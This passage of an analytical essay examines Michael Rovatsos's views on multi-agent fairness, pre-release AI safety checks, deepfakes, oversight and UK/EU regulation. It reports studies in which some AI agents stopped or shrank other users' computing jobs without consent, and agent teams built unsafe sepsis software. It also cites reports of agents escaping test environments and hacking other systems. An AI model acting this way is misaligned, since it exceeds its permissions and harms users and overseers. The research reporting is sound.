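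This is a serious limit on voluntary fairness, and Davoust and Rovatsos prove it themselves. The contract starts from the payoffs people would get without it, so those who are strong at the start keep their advantage. Rovatsos compares this to taxpayers designing their own tax system, where the richest taxpayer could veto any tax that left them worse off. The UnBias participants often cared about balance and about unhappy students, so a designer who asked people what they value might well end up with a goal that no voluntary contract can reach.

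Someone also has to enforce the contract, because the agent that pushed in would rather keep its 5. Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that "purely technical mechanisms" could enforce short agreements between software agents, but do not describe one. The economists Li and Schweinzer, in *Efficiency in strategic form games*, get a similar result by assuming that players can commit to what they negotiate and that payoffs can be verified and transferred. A ridesharing platform could probably enforce a contract about money, since it already handles the payments, but it has its own interest in the outcome. Payoffs such as an hour of someone's time or a dose of pain relief seem harder to transfer.

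The condition that agents can predict how they would play has become harder to meet since 2020. Davoust and Rovatsos thought this condition reasonable for software because agents could show each other their programs while negotiating. An agent built on a large language model may act differently from one run to the next, and another agent would learn little about what it will do by reading its code.

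### Testing the idea on today's AI agents

Such agents now work for different people in the same calendars, budgets and code. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well this works in 77 scenarios, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In the scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers had to merge code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people ordered or booked something together. In each scenario, either one agent served all the users or each user had their own agent, with or without a way to send messages.

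Separate agents did worse than the single coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, against 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also tended to stall. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

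Central control worked better where it was available, which is some evidence against the view that nobody can control such systems centrally. But it was available only because the researchers gave one agent everyone's requests. Competing firms would rarely agree to that, and neither would most strangers.

Many of the failures didn't come from greed, so a payoff contract would not have prevented them. In the group orders, another user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. At the clinic, they told agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from relatives and finish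 the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. These results support Rovatsos's broader claim that designers should work on the rules of engagement.

OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher, which brings back the problem of conflicting values. If social welfare is the goal, the higher scores count in favour of the takeovers, but a researcher whose computing job disappeared overnight would probably call it theft. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

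Agents with the same goal can also fail as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. With the rest discharged at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445.

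The teams' software missed more cases than a single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap in the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, so using a more capable model does not reliably widen or narrow the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer focused on their own part, and fewer teams tested the finished software, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but explained much less in the news task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.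 Similarly, Nickles, Rovatsos and Weiß wanted developers in 2002 to specify what each role may and must do.

The study covers only Claude models, and it assumes the single agent's balance between safety and cost is right. Nobody asked patients or hospitals whether they agree. A safety lead can make a team stick to a standard, but somebody still has to choose it, and in a hospital with a fixed budget, money spent treating one patient unnecessarily comes out of another patient's care.

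## Human oversight, safety checks and regulation

Rovatsos's fullest public comments on checking that AI systems meet safety standards are in *With an AI to the future*, a University of Edinburgh feature that his CV dates to January 2022. Its writer quotes him at length but paraphrases some of his main claims, including the one about safety checks.

### The case for checking AI before use

Rovatsos feels that AI has been "somewhat stigmatised". In his view, the problems so far arose because developers used techniques that bring new risks, such as learning from historical data that may already be biased, not because the systems were smart. One example in the feature is social media software that labelled pictures of Black people as primates. He attributes such failures to a technology sector that has often made things first and fixed them later.

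He then compares AI with older technologies. Railways and aviation were "a bit of a Wild West initially", and new medical devices and engines now have to pass rigorous checks. He thinks AI is much like them, except that it is digital, so one fault could affect millions of people almost at once. He concludes that effective safety checks would do much to make AI tools fit for purpose, and would make the public more confident in them. He also says that anyone who releases new technology has to make sure it is not harmful, which implies checking it first. He does not say who should carry out the checks or what should happen to a tool that fails.

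His account of past harms was reasonable in early 2022, but he had earlier written that there was too little concrete evidence about which algorithms organisations used and how common bias was. He made this point in *Algorithms* (Rovatsos, 2019), a UK government blog post summarising a review of research on biased algorithms that he had led for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene explained in the review, *Landscape Summary*, that one reason for the lack of evidence was outsiders' limited access to the systems and their data.

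Some newer harms depend on how capable a system is. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which biased data does not explain. Because such incidents can happen during testing, a check just before release can come too late.

In *What Do We Mean By 'Artificial Intelligence'?*, an undated explainer, Rovatsos writes that "dumb" technologies have caused humanity more problems than smart ones, and that how much control we give AI will depend on its safety rather than its intelligence. A crude formula that wrongly refuses thousands of loans, for example, should be given little control. But safety and intelligence are related. A bank can list most of the ways a loan formula might fail, but an agent that writes and runs its own software can fail in many more, so showing that it is safe takes more evidence.

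### How long the railways took

Rovatsos asks in the feature, "How long did it take to get the first railway up and running safely?" In Britain, it took about 60 years. A locomotive fatally injured a member of Parliament on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. The government gained the power to appoint railway inspectors in 1840, but Parliament did not make continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains until 1889, after runaway carriages near Armagh killed about 80 people.

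Railways became safer largely because people investigated accidents and changed the rules. That is a good reason to have inspectors, but weaker evidence that a check before use will catch the main dangers. If a digital fault can reach millions of people at once, as Rovatsos says, society needs to learn from AI accidents faster than it learned from train crashes. One option, which the feature does not discuss, is to release a system to a few people first, publish what goes wrong and only then widen access, much as in medical trials.

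One advantage of software over trains is that a company can withdraw a faulty online system within minutes, while a railway has to refit every carriage. Withdrawing it does not help people the system has already harmed, and does not work once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone may have kept a copy.

A fault that affects millions of people may be too small to notice in any one case. In 2019 Rovatsos gave the example of an algorithm that is only slightly less likely to rate a CV highly if the applicant is a woman. If such an algorithm gave a high rating to 20% of men and 19% of women, 10,000 women in every million would miss out. Yet a tester who compared 1,000 CVs from each sex would expect a difference of only ten high ratings, which could easily arise by chance. The tester would need about 25,000 CVs from each sex to have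 an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance.

Running each CV twice with only the name changed would take far fewer CVs, but it would miss an algorithm that marks applicants down for career breaks, which women take more often.

### What should a check measure?

There is no reference instrument for checking fairness, as there is for checking a blood pressure monitor. Rovatsos and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns the steps of a decision and people's chance to appeal, from outcome fairness, which concerns who ends up with what. In their example, an employer applies the same education requirement to every applicant but still gets a shortlist biased against some social groups, because education is partly a proxy for group membership. This employer would pass a check on procedure but might fail one on outcomes.

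In the 2019 post, Rovatsos says that society has not reconciled such views of fairness and cannot expect machines to do it. Safety inspectors cannot be expected to do it either, because someone with authority has to decide what counts as fair in hiring or lending before an inspector can test for it. Ideally, that person would first ask the people affected, as Rovatsos does in his research on algorithms.

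According to the review, testers usually need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups differently, but privacy law may restrict the use of that information. A government that wants bias checks therefore has to give testers a lawful way to get the data. Rovatsos and colleagues also suggest that, where nobody can remove the bias entirely, people may have to decide whether to use an algorithm at all. A safety check should therefore be able to conclude that an algorithm should not be used.

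### Models without a fixed use

Medical devices are a good comparison for the AI that Rovatsos described in 2022. He said that the systems of the time were "really only good at very narrow, single tasks". He gave getting dressed, loading the dishwasher and writing a short poem as examples of things that people do naturally but that were very hard for machines. According to the University of Edinburgh feature, he thought that machines with anything like human intelligence were at least decades away.

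Part of this was out of date within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it wrote short poems on request. The company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that by October 2026 its agents were completing without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. "Decades away" was much too slow a forecast of what machines would be able to do. Rovatsos did separate useful tools from the ambition to build human-like AI, which he saw as mostly an attempt to understand ourselves. He could still say that today's agents do not think like people, but regulators have to deal with what agents do, regardless of how they think.

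He also expected researchers to build more general AI by combining simpler systems with narrow capabilities, and said Edinburgh had recently set up a laboratory to work on this. Inspectors could have tested many parts of such a system separately, as they do with an aircraft. Developers instead trained single models that can do many kinds of work, and nobody knows all their uses in advance.

Inspectors can test a model of this kind for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power station's computers. They can also test each product built on it, for example by comparing a hospital's automated discharge letters with letters that doctors have checked. They need both kinds of test because a model with no dangerous abilities may still get a patient's dose wrong, and a tool that writes excellent letters may run on a model that can write malicious software.

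When the EU published its draft AI rules in 2021, Rovatsos observed that companies outside the traditional technology sector would become responsible for validating products that contain AI from their suppliers. Some of the testing would therefore fall to organisations with little experience of AI. Catriona Campbell, an executive at the consultancy EY, reports his observation in *The EU's Draft AI Regulations*. She saw the change as an opportunity for suppliers, users and government to work more closely together. One practical difficulty for the companies is that a supplier can change the model soon after they finish testing it.

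Even testing every product would not show what happens when AI agents work together. As the sepsis study showed, a good result for one agent is weak evidence of how well a team running on the same model will perform. Researchers in Rovatsos's field study this kind of problem, but he does not include it in his argument for safety checks.

By 2024 Rovatsos was comparing AI with cars, a comparison that suits general-purpose models better. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Peoples AI Stewardship Summit* (2024) includes a scribe's summary of his keynote in Glasgow, "AI vs Cars". According to the scribe, he said that society understands cars and has institutions, regulations and social norms for them, whereas AI often works "under the bonnet". He asked what effective AI stewardship looks like, but the scribe recorded no answer from him.

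Carmakers do not know where people will drive their cars. Society tests the vehicle, licenses the driver and polices the road instead of approving each journey. A similar approach to AI might combine tests of the model, training for the staff who use it and rules for the places where it operates. But people at the summit pointed out that AI can affect growing numbers of people much faster than cars can. The scribe also noted that an algorithm, unlike a car, may produce different outcomes for different users, so a model that works well for the people who test it may work badly for others.

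In one quotation printed beside the summary, the speaker complains that developers sometimes "throw technology over the fence" before society knows how to manage it. This sounds like Rovatsos's 2022 complaint, but the Academy does not name the speaker.

### Deepfakes and counterfeit money

The most specific rule Rovatsos proposes in the feature concerns deepfakes, which are convincing but entirely fake photos or videos. He says the rules should forbid people to create them where the public has an interest in authenticity, "unless it's made clear they're not real". He wants society to treat them like counterfeit currency.

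UK law on banknotes is stricter than Rovatsos's approach to deepfakes, which would allow them if clearly labelled. It is an offence to reproduce a banknote without the Bank of England's permission, even in an advertisement that would fool nobody. Banknotes also come from a few issuers, who build in features that are hard to copy, so a shopkeeper can check whether a note is genuine. Genuine videos have no such small group of issuers, but the nearest equivalent is a camera that digitally signs its footage, which marks real videos instead of fake ones.

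That may be the better approach, because the people most likely to label a deepfake are those who do not want to deceive anyone. A forger will leave the label off, and someone else can crop it out before reposting the video. Someone must therefore enforce Rovatsos's rule against the creator or the platform, and he does not say who.

His public-interest condition also needs a boundary. A fake speech by an election candidate clearly meets the condition, but a joke video for a friend's birthday does not. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art, and does not cover personal, non-professional use.

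Rovatsos also says that manipulating public debate is nothing new, and calls it the "bread and butter" of propaganda, lobbyists and parts of the media. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that digital faults are different because they spread so fast, since digital lies also spread fast.

### Who is in charge, and can they switch it off?

In the feature, Rovatsos hopes AI could help avert financial crises, poverty and public health emergencies, and adds that "ultimately the humans will still be in charge". As a prediction, this is hard to reconcile with the systems that Rovatsos studies, such as markets full of automated traders, which nobody can control centrally.

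An investment company can switch off its own trading program, but this will not stop a crash if everyone else's programs are selling, and during a boom no company wants to switch off first. Nobody is in charge of the market as a whole, even though each program has a human in charge of it. Stock exchanges deal with this by halting trading for everyone when prices fall too far. People can thus control a system's rules even when they cannot control every action in it, which is the most plausible reading of Rovatsos's claim. The claim holds only if somebody writes such rules in time and has the power to enforce them.

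In 2025, Rovatsos was a guest on *Should AI have a 'kill switch'?*, an episode of the BBC Radio 4 series *The Artificial Human*. A listener had asked whether a sufficiently smart AI would realise that it was a threat to society and switch itself off. Kanta Dihal, who researches the stories people tell about technology, discussed with the presenters why those stories have become more apocalyptic. According to the programme's synopsis, Rovatsos explained the issues that AI raises today and what people are doing to counter them. The synopsis does not mention any opinion of his on kill switches.

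Human oversight includes noticing that something is wrong and correcting it, as well as stopping the system. Article 14 of the AI Act reflects this by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button is of little use to an organisation that cannot manage without the system. For example, a hospital that turns off the software that schedules its operations immediately needs another way to schedule them.

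### His views on law, and the law as it stands

Rovatsos does not appear to have published a detailed proposal for regulating AI. His CV lists two panels on digital markets for the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, and a presentation to the Financial Conduct Authority, but gives only their subjects. He lists no evidence to a parliament among his talks, panels and media appearances. His 2021 article for *The Scotsman* was about Scotland's AI strategy and the role of innovation hubs in it.

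Rovatsos addresses the law most directly in the 2019 post, where he writes that legislation covers some forms of algorithmic bias but is lacking for others, and that the law can define what is legal but not necessarily what is fair. He adds that various organisations were writing standards to reduce bias, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce them.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The EU's AI Act specifies who may check a model and what can happen if it fails, which Rovatsos did not do in 2022. But providers can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's approval,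 so the Commission may not examine it until millions of people are already using it. The makers of many medical devices, by contrast, need approval from an outside body before release.

The Act also exempts research, as Campbell mentioned in 2021 when reporting Rovatsos's remarks on the draft. Some lawyers now argue that this exemption places companies' testing of unreleased models outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Act has a gap at the stage where, by Rovatsos's argument, checks are most needed.

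Britain has no comparable law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, *Business Quarter* reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. The Scottish Government is voluntarily following many of the AI Act's principles, according to GovInsider's *Governing AI in the legislative gap*.

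Rovatsos does not appear to have endorsed either the EU's approach or the UK's. When he became an adviser to the Scottish Technology Council in 2025, he spoke of attracting investment and using technology to improve everybody's lives (University of Edinburgh, *Professor Michael Rovatsos appointed to Scottish Technology Council*, 2025). He did not mention regulation, though the council's purpose is economic.

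Until Britain passes a new law, people there must rely mainly on older ones, and the gaps Rovatsos described in 2019 still matter. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability, but not income. If an algorithm treats low earners as likely criminals, a member of an ethnic minority that earns less on average may have a claim under the Act. Since 2024, a white man who suffers the same disadvantage may be able to claim too, but only because the algorithm also puts that minority at a disadvantage. If low earners were spread evenly across all the groups the Act protects, none of them could claim under it for being poor.
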